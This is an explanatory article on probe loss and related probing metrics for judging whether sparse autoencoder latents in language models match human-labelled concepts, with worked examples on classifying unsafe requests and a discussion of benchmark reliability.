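# Probe Loss as a Test of Whether Sparse Autoencoder Latents Match Labelled Concepts

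## What is a sparse autoencoder latent, and what would it mean for one to match a concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model. Researchers hope to split that activity into parts, called latents, that a person can understand. Training doesn't specify what each latent should mean, so researchers have to check afterwards whether it means anything. One way is to choose a concept, such as whether a request to a chatbot is unsafe, collect examples that people have labelled, and test how well a single latent predicts the labels. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) introduced a metric for this called probe loss. The metric's usefulness depends on what a latent is and what it means for one to match a concept.

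### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, each layer reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to that total. Most of the sparse autoencoders discussed here take their input from the residual stream.

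Trying to interpret an activation vector one entry at a time, as if each stood for a single concept such as French or anger, mostly fails. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers have therefore turned from single entries to directions. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each entry in the vector. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives one value for how far the activation points in that direction.

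Two hypotheses support the change. The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode meaningful concepts as directions. The superposition hypothesis is that a model can hold more of these directions than its vectors have entries, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives both as the reason for training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model.

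Neither hypothesis is settled, and the linear one has several versions. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) identify at least three. In one, "king" and "queen" differ by the same vector as "man" and "woman". In another, a linear classifier can read the concept off the activation. In a third, adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the model's output while leaving other concepts alone. The three are related, but Park and his co-authors could unify them only by choosing a special way of measuring angles, and there is no particular reason to treat the ordinary geometric way as the right one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) accordingly treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. A similar ambiguity affects latents.

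### How an SAE works

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries. The SAE first encodes it and then decodes it:

$$\pi = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = s(\pi), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ has $M$ entries, one per latent, where $M$ is the width of the SAE and is usually much larger than $n$. Each latent has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the direction used to compute it from the activation, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the direction it contributes to the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$. The pre-activation of latent $i$ is $\pi_i$. The rule $s$ then sets most latents to zero, so $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a few columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each scaled by its latent's value.

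Two quantities describe how well this goes. The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. They pull against each other: for a given width and training method, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out, one typically cannot make the code sparser without rebuilding the activation less faithfully. There are several ways to enforce sparsity:

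- An L1 penalty adds $\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$ to the training loss, usually with a rule $s$ (the ReLU) that turns negative pre-activations into zero. It also shrinks the latents that ought to be active, which hurts reconstruction.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and zeroes the rest, so the researcher sets L0 by hand and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes anything below it, leaves anything above it untouched, and penalises L0 directly.

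Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be very large. Templeton and her co-authors trained one with about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and from those the SAE recovered at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

### Why good training scores do not show that latents are meaningful

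The training loss rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations from few latents, and it has no term for matching concepts. Researchers hope that an SAE does this best by finding the directions the model itself uses. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence.

Gao and colleagues give a limiting case in which an SAE reconstructs its inputs perfectly but its latents don't match concepts. The SAE is infinitely wide, may use only one latent per input, and has a latent for every possible activation vector. The encoder switches on the latent that fits the input, and the decoder writes the input back. Reconstruction error is zero and L0 is 1, so no SAE could do better on the two standard measures. But this SAE is a lookup table. Two slightly different sentences about the Eiffel Tower would switch on different latents, and no latent would stand for what the sentences have in common. The limiting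 case also explains why reconstruction errors are hard to compare across widths, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, since a wider SAE can reconstruct inputs more easily.

Finite SAEs can also reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the directions that generated them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations with 100 entries, each a sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and trained four types of SAE with the correct width and L0. In the more realistic version, where some directions occurred far more often than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered practically all of them. BatchTopK, a close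 relative that limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, with a reconstruction score that most people would have thought respectable.

So an SAE can reconstruct its input well whether it has recovered nearly all of the artificial directions or almost none of them. One objection to the setup is that the artificial directions occurred independently of each other, while concepts in real text do not. Korznikov and colleagues reply that SAEs that fail this easier test are unlikely to succeed on a harder one.

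They also ran a check on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A normally trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, and one whose decoder directions were forced to stay close to their random starting points explained 79%. This small gap is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. That lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space of more than two thousand dimensions. A fairer test of random directions is the SAE whose decoder directions they froze completely, which explained 58%. Training the decoder directions therefore helps, but an SAE can explain more than half of the variance without it.

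### Probes, cross-entropy and AUROC

If the training scores cannot tell whether a latent means anything, one has to compare it with something outside the SAE. A probe does this. It is a small classifier, here a logistic regression, that takes internal values from the model and predicts a label. For one latent with value $z$, the logistic regression computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wz+b)}}$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the label is "yes", and $w$ and $b$ are two numbers fitted to the labelled examples. Suppose that the label is "unsafe request" and that some latent takes the following made-up values on four requests. The best fit then has $w \approx 0.91$ and $b \approx -1.36$.

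| Request | Label | Latent value | Predicted probability of "unsafe" | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to poison a neighbour's dog | unsafe | 3 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| A threatening letter to an ex | unsafe | 1 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| How to kill a process in Linux | safe | 2 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| A recipe for lentil soup | safe | 0 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, measured in nats. Its average over the four requests is 0.59. A probe that ignored the latent and answered 0.5 every time would average 0.69, so the latent improves the probe's predictions only a little. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. A probe that gave the Linux question a 0.99 probability of being unsafe would have a loss of 4.6 nats on that question alone.

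AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the fraction of pairs of one unsafe and one safe request in which the unsafe request scores higher. Here that is three pairs out of four (the threatening letter scores below the Linux question), so the AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe can have an excellent AUROC and still give badly wrong probabilities, which cross-entropy would penalize.

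The classifier in the example is a single-latent probe, and probe loss is the lowest cross-entropy that any single-latent probe on the SAE achieves. A k-sparse probe uses $k$ selected latents and gives each its own weight. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) interprets high accuracy at small $k$ as a sign that concepts correspond to small numbers of latents. A dense probe uses the whole activation vector instead of SAE latents.

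The reason to restrict a probe to one latent is to learn about the SAE. If the aim were only to catch unsafe requests, there would be little reason to start with a single latent. A latent's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ plus a constant, so a dense probe can imitate any probe that reads one pre-activation. The best dense probe therefore never does worse on the examples used for fitting, though it can do worse on new examples if it has overfit. A good dense probe shows that the label can be predicted linearly from the activation, and a good single-latent probe shows further that one SAE latent carries that information.

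### What "matches" might mean

Saying that a latent matches the concept of an unsafe request could mean that the latent predicts the label, that it activates only on unsafe requests, or that it affects what the model does. One of these claims can easily be true without the others.

A latent that is active on chemical vocabulary will predict the label very well in a dataset where the unsafe requests are all about explosives and the safe ones are all about cooking and travel, but it will also fire on chemistry homework. A latent that fires only on requests to forge a passport predicts the label poorly because it misses nearly all unsafe requests, even though every request it picks out is unsafe. Either latent might have no effect on whether the model refuses.

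Templeton and colleagues tested a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in more than one of these ways. To see whether it responded to anything else, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand passages on which the latent was active. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on other landmarks and monuments. To see whether the latent had any influence, they clamped it to ten times its highest observed value, and the model under study began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They acknowledged having more trouble testing how reliably the latent fires when the bridge comes up. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the latent fired strongly.

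A second latent, for errors in code, is perhaps the better example because the concept is more abstract. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose, and it also fired on division by zero. When the researchers clamped it high on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model printed the output the code would have given without the bug. This is good evidence that the latent is related to bugs and can change the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what the latent does at its normal strength, because clamping at several times the usual maximum puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself. The researchers did not claim that this latent covers every kind of code error, and they suspected that many other latents cover code errors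 too.

A probe directly tests whether the latent predicts the concept. It can show that the latent also responds to other things only if the negative examples include them. The first latent above will look worse if the safe requests include chemistry homework, but without those examples the problem will go unnoticed. A probe gives no direct evidence about whether the model uses the latent, because fitting a probe doesn't change the model. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that reaches 85% accuracy on grammatical category. This could be taken to show that the model encodes grammatical category, but the probe may simply be recognising particular words that tend to be nouns or verbs. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that both predict a concept and have a causal bearing on it, so a good probe score meets at most one of their two requirements.

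### Whose concepts?

If we had a list of the concepts a model really uses, we could test the latents much better by looking for each concept among them, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their artificial data. No such list exists for a real language model, and one might not be possible in a form people would understand, since Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses coherently but that have no natural human description. A test therefore has to use human concepts, on the assumption that the model's concepts are roughly the same. Gao and colleagues conceded that their own measure "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural".

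The assumption matters most when the score is bad. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a dense probe could detect harmful intent in users' prompts, but single latents did much worse. They saw at least two explanations, both consistent with the scores. Harmful intent might be one of the model's concepts that the SAE had failed to learn. Or it might not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the dense probe was combining many other concepts into a useful signal and the SAE was working as intended.

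## How is probe loss calculated?

Smith and colleagues compared single latents with a dense probe for harmful intent. Such a comparison requires choosing a latent, but with millions of them, there is usually no way to know in advance which one, if any, represents the concept. Gao and colleagues therefore fitted a probe to every latent and kept the best score. This makes probe loss easy to define, but the score then depends on the number of latents and examples, and on whether the probe uses latent values from before or after the SAE sets most of them to zero.

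### The procedure

Gao and colleagues collected 61 datasets, each with one yes-or-no question. For each dataset the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the language model on the $m$ labelled examples and take an activation vector from each. Subtract the average of the vector's own entries and scale the result to length 1, as in the SAE's training.
2. Compute the pre-activation $\pi_{ij}$ of every latent $i$ on every example $j$.
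3. For each latent, fit a logistic regression that predicts the label $y_j$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) from that latent's pre-activation alone.
4. Record the lowest average cross-entropy that any latent reached.

In one formula, with $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$,

$$\text{probe loss} = \min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[\,y_j \ln \sigma(w\pi_{ij}+b) + (1-y_j)\ln\big(1-\sigma(w\pi_{ij}+b)\big)\Big]$$

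Gao and colleagues omit the minus sign from the formula. As printed, it would select the worst probe, but their text makes clear that they want the lowest cross-entropy.

Gao and colleagues fit each regression by the Newton-Raphson method, which starts from a guess for $w$ and $b$, uses the slope and curvature of the loss at that point to estimate where the minimum is, moves there and repeats. The loss is convex, so the method can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best solution. If a latent separates the two classes perfectly, there is no finite solution, because the loss keeps falling towards zero as $w$ grows, and the fitting has to stop somewhere. The largest SAE they trained has 16 million latents and needs nearly a billion of these fits for 61 tasks. But each fit has only two unknowns, and they list needing little computation as one of the metric's advantages.

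The 61 tasks vary widely. Some are to decide whether a news story is about sports, whether a person is alive, or whether a person is a journalist. One is to decide whether a string is base64, a way of writing binary data in ordinary characters. Others come from collections of science questions, Amazon reviews and sentences that may or may not be grammatical. Twenty-one concern a particular two-word phrase, such as "living room" or "blood pressure", and nine concern European languages, so nearly half of the tasks are about which words or which language a text contains. The suite's closest match to unsafe requests is a collection of toxic comments and four tasks on ethics.

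Gao and colleagues do not say which token of each example they read, or whether they measured the loss on the examples they used to fit the probes. Either choice can change the score a lot.

Gao and colleagues describe their approach as similar to that of Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, who fitted k-sparse probes to the neurons of language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). Gao and colleagues probed latents instead of neurons and always set $k$ to 1. They also reused 29 of the earlier tasks, including all the two-word phrases. The arithmetic is the same, but a neuron that predicts "journalist" is a fact about the language model it belongs to, whereas a latent exists only because someone trained an SAE, so its score partly measures the quality of the SAE.

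### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe requests, and a latent is either on (1) or off (0). It is on for 80% of the unsafe requests and 10% of the safe ones. That makes 900 requests with the latent on, of which 800 are unsafe (a share of 0.889), and 1,100 with it off, of which 200 are unsafe (0.182).

The best probe predicts exactly these shares. If a fraction $q$ of a group of requests is unsafe and the probe predicts $p$ for all of them, the average loss is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=q$. A logistic regression has two adjustable numbers and an on/off latent has two values, so the probe can match both shares, with $b=-1.50$ and $w=3.58$. Starting from zero, Newton-Raphson gives $w=2.83$, then 3.48, then 3.58.

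| Requests | Number | Predicted probability of "unsafe" | Loss per request (nats) | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, latent on | 800 | 0.889 | 0.118 | 94 |
| Safe, latent on | 100 | 0.889 | 2.197 | 220 |
| Unsafe, latent off | 200 | 0.182 | 1.705 | 341 |
| Safe, latent off | 900 | 0.182 | 0.201 | 181 |

The total loss is 836 nats over 2,000 requests, or 0.418 nats per request. A probe without the latent would predict 0.5 every time and have a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats per request. The 200 unsafe requests that the latent missed account for 41% of the total loss, more than the false alarms do, although each false alarm adds more loss than each miss.

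The drop from 0.693 to 0.418 has a meaning of its own. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty, and for a balanced yes-or-no label it is $\ln 2$. The probe's loss is the average entropy that remains once the latent's state is known, which information theorists call the conditional entropy. The difference between the two is the mutual information between the label $Y$ and the latent's state $A$:

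$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid A) = 0.693 - 0.418 = 0.275 \text{ nats}$$

So this latent removes about 40% of the uncertainty about whether a request is unsafe.

The drop in loss equals the mutual information only for an on/off latent. A pre-activation can take many values, and the probe fits one S-shaped curve to all of them. If the curve fits badly, the loss drops by less than the mutual information. In an extreme case, a latent is 1 on every unsafe request and either 0 or 2, equally often, on the safe ones. Its value determines the label completely, but the best slope is zero, so the probe does no better than guessing.

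A probe loss is also hard to interpret without knowing the share of positive examples. If only 5% of requests are unsafe, and the latent still fires on 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, its loss falls from 0.418 to 0.137 nats. But always predicting 5% would give a loss of only 0.199, so the latent reduces the loss by 0.062 nats, down from 0.275 before. Anyone averaging probe losses over tasks should therefore balance the classes first or subtract each probe loss from the loss of always predicting that task's share of positives.

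### How high and how low the loss can go

On the examples used for fitting, the probe loss can never exceed the entropy of the labels, because the probe can set $w=0$ and predict the base rate. There is a lower limit too, because a dense probe can imitate any probe that reads one pre-activation. If $e_i$ is the row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that belongs to latent $i$ and $c_i$ is its constant, then

$$w\pi_i + b = w(e_i\cdot x + c_i) + b = (w e_i)\cdot x + (w c_i + b)$$

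The right-hand side is a dense probe with weights $we_i$ and constant $wc_i+b$, which gives

$$L_{\text{dense}} \;\le\; L_{\text{probe}} \;\le\; H(Y)$$

If a dense probe reaches a loss of 0.20 and the best latent reaches 0.60, the activation contains much more linear information about the label than any single latent does.

The lower limit holds only if both probes read the same token and the dense probe is trained without a penalty on large weights, since a penalty could rule out the weights that imitate the latent. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the dense probe must also read the activation after it has been centred and scaled to length 1. The limit applies to training loss, and it is uninformative when there are few examples. A dense probe on GPT-2 small has 768 weights, one for each entry of an activation, and can ordinarily separate 700 examples perfectly even when the labels are random,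 so a training loss of zero would not be evidence about the concept.

Many later tests use a latent's value after the SAE's thresholding rule, and then the lower limit doesn't always hold. Suppose an activation has a single entry, and 20% of requests are unsafe when it is $-10$ or 0, but 90% are when it is 1. A probe on the raw number can't fit all three shares, because a curve that rises from 20% at 0 to 90% at 1 must be below 20% at $-10$. A ReLU turns both $-10$ and 0 into 0, so a probe on its output can match all three shares exactly. In a TopK SAE, the thresholded value also depends on more of the activation, because a latent is kept or zeroed according to how large the other latents are.

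Thresholding can also make the loss worse. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 0.4 on every unsafe request and 0.1 on every safe one, but a pre-activation must exceed 1 to be among the top $k$. The pre-activation separates the classes perfectly, so Gao and colleagues' procedure would give this latent a probe loss of practically zero, even though the latent never fires on these requests. If concept alignment means that a latent is active when the concept is present, a low probe loss on pre-activations doesn't establish it, and one would have to check the thresholded values too.

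For k-sparse probes, the answer also depends on whether the probe uses pre-activations or thresholded latents. A weighted sum of $k$ pre-activations is still a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, so it can't have a lower training loss than the dense probe. A weighted sum of thresholded latents is more like a small neural network. Suppose unsafe requests lie at $+3$ and $-3$ along some direction and safe requests lie at 0. A dense probe limited to this direction can't separate them, because the two unsafe groups pull its slope in opposite directions. Two thresholded latents, one active at $+3$ and the other at $-3$, separate the classes perfectly. So when a k-sparse probe beats a dense one, the reason may be this extra flexibility.

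### Luck in choosing the best latent

Some of the millions of latents will match the labels by chance, and choosing the latent that matches best may select one of these chance matches.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that no latent has anything to do with the label, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which fitting one of them lowers the average loss on $m$ examples. A standard result in statistics is that $2m\Delta$ then follows, approximately, a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Its mean is 1, so an average useless latent lowers the loss by $1/(2m)$, or 0.005 nats with 100 examples. That is harmless. But the largest of $n$ independent draws from this distribution is roughly $2\ln n$, and so

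$$\Delta_{\text{best}} \approx \frac{\ln n}{m}$$

With 16 million latents, $\ln n$ is 16.6. The latent that does best by chance lowers the loss by about 0.17 nats on 100 examples and about 0.017 on 1,000. The latent that fired on 80% of unsafe and 10% of safe requests lowered it by 0.275. With 100 examples, chance alone can therefore produce more than half the reduction that a fairly good latent does.

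Widening an SAE from 131,000 latents to 16 million adds 4.8 to $\ln n$, so on 100 examples the wider SAE's probe loss would be about 0.05 nats lower even if every latent in both SAEs were useless. On 1,000 examples, the difference would be only about 0.005 nats. Researchers should rule out this effect before concluding that wider SAEs have better latents.

The estimate wrongly assumes that the latents are independent. The pre-activations of an SAE on GPT-2 small are all computed from the same 768 numbers, so a million of them give fewer than a million independent chances to match the labels by luck. The estimate also uses the far tail of the chi-square distribution, where the approximation is poor for small $m$. Even for exact chi-square draws, $2\ln n$ is a little too large (a closer calculation gives about 0.15 nats instead of 0.17). The estimate can be much too high for thresholded latents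 that rarely fire. For example, a latent that fires on 2 of 100 balanced examples can lower the loss by at most 0.014 nats. The formula is best treated as a warning about small datasets, not as a correction to subtract from published scores.

The usual remedy is to choose the latent on some examples and report its loss on others. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, did this for a method that trains one set of 8,192 latents across several image and text models. Their labels come from Open Images, a large collection of annotated photographs, and they kept the 432 labels with at least 50 positive examples. For each label they proceeded as follows:

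1. They drew as many negative examples at random as there were positives, which makes guessing cost 0.693 on every task.
2. They split the examples into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.
3. They reduced each latent to on or off, counting any value above zero as on.
4. They ranked the latents by how many positive training examples switched them on, and kept the top 20.
5. They fitted a logistic regression to each of the 20 on the training examples, chose the one with the lowest loss on the validation examples, and reported its loss on the test examples.

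The test examples aren't used to choose the latent, so a good fit that arises by chance during selection doesn't improve the score on them. The 20-candidate limit, which Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues introduced partly to save computation, also leaves fewer latents to choose from, lowering the natural logarithm of their number from 9.0 ($\ln 8192$) to 3.0 ($\ln 20$).

The protocol is a clear improvement, but two details could cause trouble. First, the ranking counts only positive examples. A latent that fires on 90% of all images, regardless of content, would rank above one that fires on 80% of cat pictures and almost nothing else, and 20 such latents would fill the candidate list. Second, some labels have few examples. A label with 50 positives leaves 15 examples for validation and 15 for testing, so chance may well decide which of the 20 candidates is chosen. The test loss is then an unbiased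 estimate for the chosen latent, but another latent might have been better. Averaging over 432 labels reduces the noise but doesn't correct for poorly chosen latents.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' score is not interchangeable with Gao and colleagues' score, although they present their test as following the earlier one. Gao and colleagues' probe uses a latent's continuous pre-activation and takes the best result from all latents, while Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' probe uses an on/off value and takes the best of 20. Apart from the effect of a mild penalty on large weights, the on/off probe's score measures mutual information in the training data, as in the worked example.

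### Probes that read several latents

Most recent tests allow the probe more than one latent. A k-sparse probe then needs a way to choose its $k$ latents, because there are too many combinations to try them all. For $k=16$ and 131,000 latents, the number of combinations has 69 digits.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used the difference between class means. For each latent they took its average thresholded value over the positive training examples $T_1$ and over the negative ones $T_0$, and computed

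$$d_i = \left|\;\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1} z_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0} z_{ij}\;\right|$$

They kept the $k$ latents with the largest $d_i$, mostly with $k$ at 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty. This penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, which drives some of them to exactly zero, so the final probe may use fewer than $k$ latents. They chose the penalty's strength on validation data and scored the probe on separate test data. Each dataset had at least 100 test examples, and the average was about 1,900.

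Selecting latents by mean difference is quick, but it favours those with large values. Suppose one latent has the value 0.5 on every unsafe request and 0 on every safe one, while a second has the value 20 whenever it fires, which it does on 30% of unsafe and 25% of safe requests. The first is a perfect detector with a mean difference of 0.5. The second is nearly useless, with a loss of 0.692, but its mean difference is 1.0, so the rule would choose it at $k=1$. A poor score at $k=1$ can therefore come from the selection rule even when the SAE has a good latent. Gao and colleagues' search over all latents avoids this problem, and larger values of $k$ reduce it. Kantamneni and colleagues compromised in one part of their study by fitting a separate single-latent probe to each of the 128 latents with the largest mean differences and keeping the best.

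Two versions of k-sparse probing are in common use through SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for comparing SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes both. The original version has five datasets, on attributes such as language and profession, and fits a k-sparse logistic regression to the latents. The newer version, sae-probes, follows Kantamneni and colleagues. It has 113 datasets and an L1 penalty, and it sets the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which rotates the examples between training and validation data.

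The 113 datasets include the 21 two-word phrases and three of the four ethics tasks that Gao and colleagues used. Others involve predicting whether a headline made the front page, which New York borough a place is in, which kind of cancer a medical text discusses, or whether a text message is spam. Another comes from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and is much closer to the problem of unsafe requests than most of the older tasks.

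Running the same test at several values of $k$ can show whether information is missing or spread across many latents. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to the top 1, 2 and 5 latents and to all of them, while repeatedly training language models on their own output. In the smaller of their two models, after they adapted the SAE to the changed model, the probes on all latents recovered while those on a few latents stayed worse, so the information was still present but spread across more latents.

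The probe loss of a single latent can change even when the reconstruction and the loss of a probe on all the latents do not. A simplified autoencoder with no thresholding illustrates why. Any rotation of its latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and a probe on all the latents can adjust its weights to compensate, but a probe on one latent can't. Suppose there are two independent latents, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and the first gives the label exactly, so its probe loss is practically zero. After a 45-degree rotation, each new latent is the sum or difference of the old ones divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Half of the time that value is 0, which leaves the label undecided, so the best probe loss rises to 0.35 nats. A sparse autoencoder is not free to rotate in this way, because most rotations would make its latents less sparse.

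### Which token to read

An SAE produces a set of latent values for every token, but the label usually applies to the whole text. When it does, each latent's values across the tokens must be combined into one.

Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token, reasoning that the model has processed everything relevant by then. This keeps the link between latents and the dense probe simple, but it makes the test sensitive to how texts end. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, one latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often than the human texts, which more often ended in a space. That latent would probably have scored very differently at another position.

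The alternative is pooling, which combines values from all tokens, typically by taking each latent's maximum. This suits concepts that appear in only one part of a request, such as a single sentence about poison in a long story. But the pooled values can also depend on text length. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire somewhere in about 10% of ten-token requests and 47% of 64-token ones, so it will seem to detect unsafe requests if they are longer than the safe ones in the dataset.

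A fair test of pooled SAE probes also needs a dense baseline that can use every token. On 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that last-token SAE probes beat a dense last-token probe 2.2% of the time. When the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over all tokens, with $k=128$, they won 19.6% of the time. The researchers then added a dense probe that also uses all tokens, learning how much weight to put on each token as well as what to read from it. When both kinds of probe could use either pooling or the last token, the SAE probes won 8.7% of the time. Much of the pooled latents' apparent advantage had come from comparing them with a probe that read only one token.

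### Loss, accuracy and AUROC

The last choice is which measure to report. Gao and colleagues and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report cross-entropy, Kantamneni and colleagues report AUROC, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports accuracy for both SAEBench versions. Which of two latents is better can depend on the measure. The following example uses three made-up on/off latents and equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests.

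| Fires on unsafe | Fires on safe | Accuracy | AUROC | Probe loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.418 |
| 85% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.423 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.351 |

All three latents have the same accuracy. They also have the same AUROC if a pair with equal scores counts as half, because AUROC equals accuracy for an on/off latent with balanced classes. Only their losses differ, and the loss is clearly lowest for the latent that never fires on a safe request. When that latent fires, the label is certain, and cross-entropy is lower when a correct prediction is more confident.

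Probe loss also rises sharply when a probe is confident and wrong. Without a penalty on large weights, the probe for the third latent would predict a probability of almost exactly 1 whenever the latent fires. A single safe request in the test set that activated the latent could then add more to the loss than all the other requests together, while accuracy and AUROC would hardly change. This is a good reason to use a weight penalty when reporting test loss, even for a probe with a single weight.

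When unsafe requests are rare, accuracy can fail to show that a latent is useful. The latent discussed earlier fires on 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones. If 5% of requests are unsafe, only 30% of the requests it fires on are unsafe, so the most accurate prediction is always "safe". The probe is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the latent. The AUROC is still 0.85, because it does not depend on the base rate, and the latent still lowers the loss from 0.199 to 0.137.

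## Does a better probe score show that an autoencoder has learned better latents?

Researchers mostly use probe scores to compare SAEs, training several and keeping the design that scores best. This works only if the better score comes from better latents. But noise in the test can also improve a score. So can making the SAE wider, because even random directions carry some information about most labels, and a wider SAE offers more latents to choose from.

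### Early results on GPT-2 small and GPT-4

Gao and colleagues scored SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4. On GPT-2 small, wider SAEs generally had a lower probe loss. Increasing the number of active latents per token first lowered the loss and then raised it. The rise began at or before 512 active latents, which is two-thirds of the 768 entries in the activation vector, so an SAE with that setting is hardly sparse. TopK SAEs generally scored better than ReLU SAEs, and latents of both kinds scored much better than single entries of the residual stream. On GPT-4, latents also scored better than single entries, and the probe loss kept falling during training even though the SAE was trained without labels.

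The improvement during training is probably the most convincing of these results. An SAE has as many latents at the start of training as at the end, so a larger choice of latents can't explain it. The comparison with single entries is weaker because an SAE has thousands or millions of latents, and the best of a million directions will tend to beat the best of 768 even if all of them are random. A fairer baseline would have as many random directions as the SAE has latents. The same worry applies to the result on width, since a wider SAE has more latents to choose from.

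Gao and colleagues also used an automatic method to explain each latent as a set of short token patterns, then checked how well the patterns predicted when the latent fired. More active latents made these explanations worse over the same range in which probe loss improved, so whether the latents got better depended on the measure. They listed the noisiness of the probe metric among their limitations and thought that more and better tasks would help.

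### How large a difference is more than noise?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin audited six tests from SAEBench, a suite he helped write. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Since the SAE never changed, any spread in the scores is noise from the test.

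| Test | Latents in the probe | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes | 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Older version | 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Older version | 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

The last column gives how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before a researcher can be 95% confident that the difference isn't noise. If a single score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two scores has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. With $s$ known exactly, the threshold would be $1.96\,s\sqrt{2}$. But five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin replaced 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

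$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

A researcher who gets 0.72 for one SAE and 0.75 for another on the older single-latent test therefore can't tell which is better. On sae-probes, the newer version, the same gap would be more than seven times the threshold. Chanin attributes the reliability of sae-probes to its much larger number of datasets and to how it sets the probe's weight penalty.

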